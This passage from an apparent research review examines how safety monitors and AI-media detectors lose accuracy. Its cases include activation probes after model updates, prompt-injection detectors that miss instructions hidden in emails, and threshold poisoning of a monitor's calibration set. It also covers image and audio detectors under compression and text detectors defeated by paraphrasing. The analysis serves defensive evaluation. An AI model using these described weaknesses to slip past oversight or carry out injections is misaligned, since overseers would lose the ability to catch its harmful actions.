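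In Phase 1 of Shire and Kim's study, the probe failed closed in eight of nine cases. In Phase 2, it failed closed in two of nine and open in one. Four of the ten fail-closed cases were borderline, with ratios below 2 in some of the random divisions.

The difference between the phases doesn't show which kind of update is more dangerous, because the phases differed in several ways. Phase 1 mostly replaced base models with instruction-trained ones and gave both the raw text of the prompt. Phase 2 mostly replaced one instruction-trained model with another, wrapped prompts in each model's chat format, and used only one of the two datasets. Shire and Kim also chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule written in advance, which they hadn't done for Phase 1. The results also depend on how the probe reads the prompt. When they used only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over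 the user's words, and reselected the layer accordingly, no Phase 2 case failed closed and two more failed open.

A company with a working chatbot is more likely to make an update like those in Phase 2, so three in nine is probably the more relevant figure, but nine cases are too few for a reliable rate.

Even when the FPR is stable, the monitor's behavior can change for some users. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the FPR on the main test set rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

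Safety training may shift a probe's scores more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model for 25 steps on general instructions, and the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on a safety dataset instead, it was 21 times its target. Longer training didn't increase the error. They suspect that safety training shifts harmless prompts toward what the probe treats as harmful, but they made only one training run of each kind.

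### Checks that miss the change

A developer might check whether a probe still works after an update by comparing its AUROC before and after. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports 2,520 such tests on two language models, which checked for AUROC drops of at least 0.05 and for values below 0.70. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a drop of 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, did so in 43%. So updates can also damage the ranking, and comparing AUROC detects this.

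By Duan's criteria, however, none of the 18 probes in Shire and Kim's study had gone stale, although the FPR had at least doubled or halved in 11 of them. Fine-tuning also harmed the ranking more in Duan's study. Duan's LoRA updates lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037, while Shire and Kim's own nine fine-tunes lowered it by about 0.009. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference.

Shire and Kim's alternative uses the harmless prompts that set the original threshold. The developer runs them through the updated model, takes the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, and puts these into the formula for the FPR. The check needs no new labels and raises an alarm if the estimated FPR has doubled or halved. Shire and Kim compared it with other checks on 156 probes from the Phase 1 updates, at many layers.

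| Check after an update | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated FPR | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last check detects nearly every change, including ones that don't matter. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold works about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume a normal distribution, so it is the simpler choice. Comparing the models' activations directly is less useful. For the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 at every layer (1 is a perfect match), yet the FPR tripled.

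The estimate works because the mean and spread explain most of the change in FPR. To test this, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched each probe's old scores to match the new mean and spread, then calculated the resulting change in FPR. In 90.5% of 63 Phase 2 cases, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change, as they had predicted before seeing the scores. With shifting alone, the figure was 73%. Among the 22 cases where the FPR had really changed, the figures were 77% with both adjustments and 41% with shifting alone.

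### Scores that change without an update

The same model can also give slightly different activations for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result, and a graphics chip may use a different order depending on how many requests it processes together. To test whether these differences affect probes, Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models and ran them with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests and with three number formats that round more or less finely.

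When a probe read the end of the prompt, changing the batch size or format changed 0.076% of its verdicts. In the most precise format, changing only the batch size never changed a verdict in 201,960 comparisons.

Probes that read the model's reply were less consistent. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, mainly because the replies themselves had diverged. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. Where the replies differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

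These changes don't push the FPR in one direction. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts switched one way and 6,813 the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points and AUROC by no more than 0.05 points. A monitor can therefore give different verdicts on the same request while its average error rates stay the same, which matters to someone appealing a refusal or a developer trying to reproduce a missed attack. Khatri suggests using software that gives the same result at every batch size, or running the finished reply through the model again in a fixed way before probing it.

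The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam messages, which are fairly easy tasks. A safety probe with a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate may have more cases close to it, and Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive. The study's batches were also small for a commercial service.

### Setting a new threshold

If an update has moved the scores, the developer can run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a threshold that flags 1% of them, without changing the probe. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each of the nine Phase 1 cases, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

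A new threshold does not necessarily return recall to its old value. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update it caught 79%, but with many false alarms, and with the new threshold it caught 35%. In most of the other cases, recall with the new threshold was close to its original level or above it.

The near-perfect FPRs are averages over 1,000 random divisions, and a developer sets the threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about ten high-scoring prompts, and ten is a small sample. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples are needed:

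n ≈ 4/(r²p),

where p is the target FPR and r is the acceptable relative error, at roughly 95% confidence. For an FPR of 1%, give or take a quarter, the developer needs 6,400 examples. For 0.1% the number is 64,000, and for 0.01% it is 640,000. By the same rule, 1,000 examples and a target of 1% give an error of about 63% either way, so the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, also proposes a way for people who use the scores to keep the same settings across releases. For each release, the developer fits a new conversion from raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1%, and 0.7 means 0.01%. A customer who blocks everything above 0.5 can then keep that threshold. In a test on credit card fraud, Berlin fitted the conversion on 59,706 legitimate transactions and checked it on 139,315 others. At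 a target of 0.1% the FPR was 0.1005%, and at a target of 0.01% it was 0.0093%. Both sets came from a random split of the same data, so the test shows that the conversion works when legitimate transactions stay the same, but not whether it works when they change, as they may in deployment.

The harmless examples used to set a threshold have to resemble those the monitor will process in deployment. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, set a threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset and applied it to another with different harmless prompts. The monitor caught 3% of the harmful prompts, compared with 25% for a threshold suited to the new dataset.

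Recent traffic would solve that problem, but the share of harmful requests in it is unknown, which also complicates any test on a live stream of scores. One of Shire and Kim's methods sets the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of traffic as before. This worked while 1% of requests were harmful. When the share rose to 5% after the update, the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant, just as it would have if scores had drifted upward. On one dataset, recall fell to 20–23%.

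The stored set must also be trustworthy. Shire and Kim found that an attacker who slips a few high-scoring harmful prompts into the set can make the monitor miss almost everything, because so few prompts determine the threshold. Labeling mistakes could have a similar effect if they involve high-scoring prompts.

### When a new threshold can't help

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares the two kinds of failure on artificial scores. When all the scores moved by the same amount, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, but AUROC did not change. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the difference between the classes became smaller relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

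Real changes in the inputs often worsen the ranking and also make the old threshold unsuitable. Luo and colleagues built a monitor that scores prompts using a language model's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model connects different parts of a text. On a new dataset, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, and its F1 at the old threshold fell from 0.93 to 0.56. Choosing a new threshold using labeled examples raised F1 only to 0.66.

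The researchers conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. But the datasets had different shares of harmful prompts, which affects F1. When they weighted both datasets to be half harmful, a threshold chosen on the old data had an F1 of 0.790 on the new data, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. On this dataset, the changed mix of prompts seems to explain much of the threshold's apparent failure. In another test, they encoded all the prompts, harmful and harmless, so that they no longer read as ordinary language. AUROC dropped to about 0.5, which is no better than random guessing, so no threshold would be useful.

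*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that widely available prompt-injection detectors lost separation. The study tested one detector from ProtectAI, two from Meta called Prompt-Guard-2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model asked whether each text contained an injection. Biswas set each threshold at an FPR of 1% on ordinary prompts, then kept it for other kinds of input. The hardest were "hijacks", which are instructions inside an email or table, such as an order to answer in another language, that change what the assistant does without mentioning anything harmful.

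| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Hijacks missed | AUROC on hijacks | Hijacks missed with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 55% | 14% | 69% | 0.42 | 99% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 53% | 1% | 69% | 0.63 | 96% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 84% | 8% | 97% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 8% | 81% | 0.91 | not reported |

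The new thresholds restored an FPR of 1% on the emails and tables, but the three specialized detectors then missed more attacks. The ProtectAI detector had flagged 40% of the harmless documents with its old threshold. Its AUROC of 0.42 means that a harmless document usually scored higher than one containing a hijack, so with any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the harmless documents, it missed nearly all the hijacks. These detectors need different training. The evidence comes from 150 hijacks in a single benchmark, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

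Biswas also read each score as a probability of attack and found that, on average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% probability of being harmless. This is partly because the thresholds were so low. The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed had to get more than a 99.6% probability of being harmless. Biswas acknowledges this but reports that the missed attacks mostly scored well below the thresholds. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer therefore wouldn't catch these attacks, because their scores are too low to count as uncertain.

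Calibration error, the usual measure of whether scores can be read as probabilities, didn't reveal the problem. It is 0 for perfect probabilities. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on injected scams and misinformation, it was 0.06 over all documents but 0.91 over the attacks alone. The overall error was low because 93% of the documents were harmless and the detector correctly gave them low scores. Scores that are poor probabilities can still work with a suitable threshold. This detector caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was so low that even a score of 0.01 counted as an alarm.

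Biswas attributes Qwen2.5-7B's failure on hijacks purely to the threshold, because the model's AUROC was still 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would catch more hijacks. But if harmful and harmless scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 would correspond to a recall of only about 33% at an FPR of 1%. The real scores may be distributed differently, so the gain from a new threshold has to be measured.

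Harmless prompts are enough to reset the threshold and restore the false positive rate. But that rate will look equally good whether the scores have only shifted or the monitor can no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring recall at the new threshold, which takes labeled harmful examples.

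## What do compression and resharing do to detectors of AI-made media?

Many detectors of AI-made media look for traces that are too faint for people to notice. Apps and websites often compress and resize the files people share, which can erase those traces or add similar ones to genuine files.

### How JPEG compression removes a trace

Image generators often enlarge a picture as they build it, which leaves regular patterns among neighboring pixels. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) describe grid-like patterns in images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator. Diffusion models, which many newer image generators use, leave different traces that vary more between models.

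JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. When saving the file, the software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies that number by the step size. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

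Suppose a generator leaves a trace that has a coefficient of 20 in the finest pattern and changes a pixel's brightness by at most 5 levels out of 255. In the usual JPEG brightness table, the step for that pattern is 10 at quality 95, so the software stores 20/10 = 2 and the trace survives. At quality 65 the step is 69, so 20/69 = 0.29 rounds to 0 and the trace is lost.

Resizing has a similar effect because it calculates each new pixel from several old ones. A screenshot often resizes an image, and sharing the screenshot may compress it again. Photographing a screen or a print replaces every pixel with a new measurement. Processing can also cause false alarms because, as Grommelt and colleagues point out, its traces sometimes closely resemble those of diffusion models.

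*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) measures the loss of accuracy on 20 sets of images, keeping each detector's threshold fixed. The table shows balanced accuracy. CuRe is the paper's own method.

| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 30 | Reduced to half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
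| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

GAPL handled smaller images well but lost 17 points under heavy compression, so results from one kind of processing are a poor guide to another. Changes that are mild on their own can also do damage when combined. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing an image once and saving it again as a JPEG lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points.

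Real sharing can hurt detectors even more. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced RRDataset, a collection of real and AI-made images that the researchers sent over the internet or recaptured from physical or on-screen copies. According to *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), the images went through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms. SPECTRA-Net's own detector caught 76.7% of the original fakes but 45.4% of the recaptured ones.

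*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that two specialized detectors, SAFE and NPR, caught fewer than 1% of fakes that had been shared or recaptured. A simple classifier built on MetaCLIP2, a large general-purpose vision model, was still about 72% accurate. The paper suggests that such models also respond to a scene's structure and content, which survive better than pixel-level traces.

### When the file format gives the answer away

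Compression can also expose a shortcut that a detector learned in training. GenImage, a widely used dataset, stores real photographs as JPEGs and AI-made images as PNGs, a format that loses no detail. A detector can do well on it by recognizing JPEG compression.

When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the fakes, detectors trained on GenImage labeled many of them as real. That result alone doesn't prove that the detectors had learned the shortcut, because compression may have destroyed the traces of generation. So the researchers also compressed genuine photographs, which have no such traces to lose. One detector recognized 80.4% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 94.8% at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, which shows that it used compression as a sign that a photograph was genuine.

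Detectors also used image size as a shortcut, making more mistakes on real photographs that were about the same size as the fakes in their training data. When the researchers matched the compression and sizes of the real and fake images before training, the average accuracy of two detector designs on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

The same problem can spoil a test set. *Fusion Under Component Failure* checked 250 real and 250 AI-made faces and found that each class had its own JPEG step sizes, so a program could separate real from AI-made faces using the file headers alone. The detector AIDE-PROGAN had an AUROC of 0.996 on that collection, but the study's results can't show how much of that score came from recognizing AI-made faces.

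A shortcut may also explain an odd result in *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on images full of text, such as receipts, posters and tables. The fakes were made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector, NPR, caught 81% of the fakes and flagged 3% of the real images. When the images were compressed as JPEGs at quality 65, it caught almost none of the fakes. Yet a strong blur, which also removes fine detail, hardly changed its accuracy. All the fakes were PNG files, while some of the real images were JPEGs, so NPR may have been relying partly on signs of compression to tell real from fake. The researchers didn't test this, and they attribute the failure to lost detail.

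Developers can remove the format shortcut by giving real and fake images the same compression history. For testing, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses GenImage's fakes to about the same quality as its real photographs, and also uses another dataset in which both real and fake images are uncompressed.

### The deepfakes of 2024

By 2024, several public detectors had nearly perfect scores on academic datasets. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* on media that people had found online and suspected was fake. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to everyone that September. The rest came from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated.

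The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labeled it by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation. They left out items they could not decide on.

The table shows AUROC. For the last column, the researchers trained each detector further on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest.

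| Medium | Detector | Earlier test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Images | UnivFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
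| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, so a detector that falls 50% from a perfect score does no better than chance. The video figures in the table, however, imply a fall of about 41%.

Compression is only one possible cause, because the collection also contains newer kinds of fakes, more languages and more varied scenes than the older datasets. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models. Even after further training, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music.

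The best commercial tools were more accurate than the best public detectors, even after the public detectors were trained further. They scored 78% versus 75% on video, 89% versus 86% on audio, and 82% versus 69% on images. The audio comparison is biased toward commercial tools, because when the labelers couldn't trace a recording to a source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

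The researchers also estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, but they didn't test any. They based the estimate on a second check of about a tenth of the labels, in which the team leader disagreed with 6.6% to 9% of those checked. The check measures how consistently people label items when they can search for the original source, whereas a detector has only the file.

### Fakes that circulate with the news

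*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test built from images that people had shared online, often as evidence for claims about public events. Language models regularly searched news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for candidates. Human reviewers then checked the evidence that AI had made or edited each image, such as an admission by its creator or a copy of the original photograph. The researchers used no detectors to choose the images, and they kept screenshots and compressed copies if the subject was still clear.

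The benchmark has 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. The researchers tested ten visual detectors, six multimodal models trained for forensic work, and eight general multimodal models, which are chatbots that can read images.

| Detectors | Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Forensic multimodal models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
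| General multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

Even the best model missed 40% of the fakes. If 1 image in 100 were fake, about 28% of its flags would be correct.

All ten visual detectors had lower balanced accuracy here than their averages on eight other benchmarks. Here are five of them.

| Visual detector | Balanced accuracy, other benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, WildAIGC-Bench | AUROC, other benchmarks | AUROC, WildAIGC-Bench |
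|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 0.986 | 0.566 |
| OmniAID | 90.9% | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.721 |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 0.923 | 0.747 |
| DDA | 85.1% | 64.6% | 0.921 | 0.693 |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 0.838 | 0.463 |

Yu and colleagues built PE-518 themselves by training a large vision model on three collections of real and fake images. It missed 7% of fakes on the other benchmarks and 77% on this one, while its FPR fell slightly. Its AUROC here was 0.566, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Its earlier average is slightly inflated because some of its training data came from WildRF, one of the eight benchmarks.

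Compression probably isn't the main reason PE-518 failed. Its training included compressed, blurred and noisy images, and its balanced accuracy was still 90.7% on RRDataset, which includes reshared and recaptured images. WildAIGC-Bench also contains edits that leave most of a real photograph unchanged. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the edited version as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 models both flagged the edited version and accepted the original.

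The researchers had the original photograph for 20 edits. PE-518 scored the edit higher than the original in 9 of the 20 pairs, about what guessing would achieve, and never classified both images in a pair correctly. B-Free scored the edit higher in 13 pairs but classified both images correctly in only 4, because no single threshold suited all the pairs.

The researchers tested 126 fakes both as people had shared them, often with a caption and buttons around the picture, and cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised average recall by 5.0 points for visual detectors and 4.6 for forensic models, but lowered it by 12.8 points for general models. Many visual detectors shrink the whole file to a fixed size, so the picture fills more of their input after cropping.

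General models can read the text that cropping removes. GPT-5.6-sol flagged a picture of a train with the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the picture as real once the watermark was gone. The general models' average recall fell by 45 points on 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, and rose by 1 point on 35 posts where it removed neither.

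Some general models also used background knowledge about events. Kimi-K3's response to a cropped fake of the Hollywood sign on fire cited the real sign's survival of the January 2025 wildfires, as well as odd letters and flames. GPT-5.6-sol's response described the fire and terrain as plausible and classified the image as real. Compression doesn't erase background knowledge, but the relevant facts may not be available yet for a fake about breaking news. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on the circulating fakes. If so, those models' scores overstate their performance on new ones.

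The general models weren't part of the comparison with the other eight benchmarks, so their better results here don't show that they lose less accuracy when the data changes.

The test images also came largely from a few sources. One fact-checking site supplied 131 of the 600 fakes, and five news outlets supplied 565 of the 638 genuine photographs. The false-positive rates were therefore measured mostly on photographs from publishers' own pages, and could differ for genuine photographs that people have screenshotted and reposted. When the researchers gave each source page equal weight, Gemini-3.8-Flash still ranked first, but its balanced accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6%.

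Each group of detectors caught some fakes that the others missed, so Yu and colleagues tried flagging an image if either of two models classified it as fake. Pairing a visual detector with a general model typically raised recall by 9.4 points, but it also raised the false positive rate by 9.0 points. Balanced accuracy improved in 35 of 80 such pairs. When fakes are rare, the extra false alarms would usually outweigh the benefit of catching more fakes.

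### How far training on degraded images helps

Developers can compress, blur and resize their training images so that a detector learns to work without the most fragile traces. A 2026 competition shows how well this can work when the test uses similar kinds of damage. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 108,750 real images and 185,750 AI-made ones from 42 generators. The organizers altered half of the test images with a random series of one to five changes, drawn from a pool that included compression, blur, noise and invisible watermarks. They treated real and AI-made images alike, which removes the format shortcut.

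Twenty teams submitted valid final entries. The table shows AUROC for four of the top nine.

| Team | Place | Unchanged images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 1 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 3 | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| vincentlc | 5 | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| Shallow Real | 9 | 0.995 | 0.834 |

MICV and Shallow Real scored almost the same on unchanged images, but those scores did not predict how much they would differ on degraded ones. There, a real image outscored a fake about 3% of the time for MICV and 17% of the time for Shallow Real.

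The winning team, MICV, trained on millions of images with increasingly severe combinations of damage, but it also combined six large vision models, and the contest results don't show how much each choice helped. Degraded training images alone don't explain the win, because the team vincentlc degraded every training image in its best run and still finished well behind MICV. Two members of MICV later worked on WildAIGC-Bench, but that benchmark's published results don't include MICV's system.

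*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) compared the same detectors before and after training on its new dataset of 1.43 million images. Each fake was generated from a description of a real image so that detectors could not identify fakes by their subject matter. The training images had ordinary damage such as JPEG compression, blur, noise and cropping. The tests added types absent from the training images, including repeated recompression and compression by neural networks. These AUROCs come from the hardest set, where the real and AI-made images closely resemble each other.

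| Detector | Clean: before training | Clean: after training | Degraded: before training | Degraded: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.422 | 0.752 |
| DRCT | 0.656 | 0.826 | 0.535 | 0.685 |
| Effort | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.637 |
| RINE | 0.547 | 0.851 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
| SPAI | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.594 |

Training raised the best score on degraded images to 0.752, from 0.550 for the best existing specialized detector. That is a large improvement, but the detector would still rate a real image as more likely to be fake than an actual fake about a quarter of the time. Scores on clean images rose too, so some of the gain must come from learning about newer generators rather than from practice with damaged images. After training, degradation still lowered UnivFD's score by 7 points and RINE's by 22.

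At a fixed threshold of 0.5, processing generally made specialized detectors miss more fakes and flag more real images as fake. Repeated compression mostly added missed fakes, while compression by neural networks mostly added false alarms. General multimodal models became more likely to call an image fake whether or not it was, and their median AUROC fell from 0.625 to 0.538.

That is much weaker than the general models' performance on WildAIGC-Bench, though the comparison is loose because the models were different. REALIS images come without captions or news events, so the contrast fits the idea that general models did well on WildAIGC-Bench partly because of context and knowledge, and not because they are better at finding traces of generation.

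A detector with a good AUROC can also miss many fakes if its threshold is badly set. On images from one generator, a trained detector called DMID had an AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of the fakes at the default threshold of 0.5.

### Audio detectors with thresholds set in advance

Researchers often report an audio detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test recordings are fake, and nobody has those labels in deployment. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested detectors with thresholds taken from other data.

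Five detectors trained on ASVspoof5, a standard dataset of genuine and fake speech, were tested on two other datasets. In-the-Wild contains real and fake recordings of celebrities from social media. SocialDF is newer and comes mostly from Instagram. The best detector on In-the-Wild combines AASIST with a large pretrained speech model, Wav2Vec2. Its equal error rate was 7.4% on ASVspoof5 and 10.6% on In-the-Wild.

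The detector's reported F1 on In-the-Wild was 91.4% with a threshold chosen on those same recordings, 77.6% with the equal-error threshold from ASVspoof5, and 64.7% with a 50% probability cutoff.

Part of that fall seems to come from a change in how the F1 score was calculated. The scores published for thresholds chosen on the test recordings match the F1 for genuine recordings alone, but those for thresholds set in advance appear to average the F1 for genuine recordings and the F1 for fakes. On SocialDF, for example, a detector called all 1,470 recordings genuine, which would give an F1 of 51.0% for genuine recordings and 0% for fakes. The published score is 25.5%, the average of the two.

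The published error rates are enough to recalculate the first set of scores as averages. The second column below shows this estimate for In-the-Wild, and the other columns show the published scores.

| Detector | F1, threshold from the test recordings | F1, recalculated | F1, equal-error threshold from ASVspoof5 | F1, best-F1 threshold from ASVspoof5 | F1, 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 91% | 89% | 78% | 88% | 65% |
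| Nes2Net | 89% | 86% | 85% | 86% | 65% |
| Whisper-based detector | 81% | 76% | 69% | 69% | 46% |
| AASIST | 78% | 73% | 49% | 44% | 67% |

The loss depends heavily on how the developer picks the threshold, and the best choice differs between detectors. Nes2Net lost almost nothing with either threshold from ASVspoof5 but about 21 points with the 50% cutoff. For AASIST, the 50% cutoff was the best of the three.

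Schäfer and Steinebach also report that the Wav2Vec2 detector's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 81.6% when they used the equal-error threshold from ASVspoof5. But an equal error rate of 10.6% means 89.4% accuracy at the original threshold, so accuracy probably fell.

On SocialDF, no threshold worked well. When the detectors were given only the first four seconds of each recording, their equal error rates ranged from 48% to 61% (guessing would give 50%). Averaging scores over the whole recording lowered the best rate to 38%. The three detectors with reported full-length results classified every recording as genuine at the 50% cutoff.

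Schäfer and Steinebach suggest that newer fakes or compression by social media sites could explain the poor results, but they tested neither explanation. The labels may also contribute. SocialDF is a collection of videos, and the researchers extracted the sound from each one. If some of the fakes combine an altered face with a genuine voice, the test penalizes an audio detector for correctly calling the voice genuine.

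## What do rewording and editing do to detectors of AI-written text?

Unlike images, text keeps its detail when people share it, but they often correct its grammar, paste it from one program into another, translate it, or ask a chatbot to improve it. How a detector responds to these changes depends on what it measures.

### Two kinds of text detector

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. AI-written text tends to contain more probable words than human writing, because language models use these probabilities to choose their words. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

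perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

and a low perplexity suggests AI.

Suppose each of the eight words in "The doctor told him to get more rest" has a probability of 1/4, so the sentence's perplexity is 4. If an editor changes "rest" to "repose", and "repose" has a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity doubles to 8. A single word matters less in a longer text, but a thorough edit changes many words.

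Developers can limit the effect of rare words by capping how much each one counts. If the detector treated every probability below 1/64 as 1/64, the perplexity in this example would rise only to 5.7. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tested this kind of cap on seven detectors and found that it can make them more robust, though the benefit varied.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on texts labeled as human or AI-written. Many are versions of RoBERTa, a small language model. One classifier, RADAR, was trained in competition with a program that paraphrased AI text to evade detection. A classifier can use many features of the writing, and most of them stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym, such as "rest" with "repose".

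In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms. Binoculars, which compares the word probabilities of two related language models, detected 74% of the AI texts before the change and 30% after. RADAR's recall fell less, from 24% to 16%, but it still detected fewer texts than Binoculars.

### The findings of 2023

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues tested detectors on AI text that they had paraphrased with a model called DIPPER. One detector, DetectGPT, checks how much less probable a text becomes when a few of its words change. As *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) recounts, paraphrasing lowered DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. As a defense, the researchers proposed that companies running language models store everything a model writes and search the collection for close matches. With 15 million stored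 texts, this method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that the detectors flagged them because of their limited vocabulary.

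*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

### Editing the human text too

Tests of paraphrasing usually change only the AI text and compare it with untouched human text. But people edit their own writing too, so Shill and Nandi applied the same edits to both. Let S be a detector's score, H the human texts, M the AI texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after edit a. The two ways of testing are then

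one-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided AUROC = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

A detector that picks up only signs of editing can do well on the one-sided test, where only the AI texts have been edited. The two-sided test removes that advantage because the human texts have been edited too.

Shill and Nandi ran nine detectors on 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They tested eleven kinds of edit on RAID and seven on DetectRL. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the unedited human texts in one half of the sample, then kept it fixed. In the other half, the detectors flagged 1.1% of the unedited human texts from RAID and 0.9% of those from DetectRL.

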